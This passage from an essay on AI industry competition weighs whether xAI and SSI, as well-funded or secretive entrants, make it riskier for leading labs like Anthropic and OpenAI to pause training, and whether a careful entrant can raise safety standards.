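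The critics' better argument is that the two labs reduce how long a leading lab can pause. A lab that stops training gives its pursuers time to catch up, and better-funded pursuers catch up faster. Grok 4.7 is well behind, but xAI has enough computers to close a gap quickly if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, so it makes a long pause riskier for them even when its own model is mediocre. SSI adds uncertainty, because nobody knows how far along it is. OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and a secretive lab with $8 billion makes that problem worse.

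Defenders can answer that a careful entrant raises safety standards as well as speeding up the race, which is Amodei's case for Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that a lab can raise standards from second place, without trying to lead. Even if Amodei is right, his argument applies only to a lab whose practices are better than its rivals' and visible enough to copy. Independent graders have rated xAI's safety practices below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SSI's practices might be better than anyone's, but other companies can't copy them because they haven't seen them.
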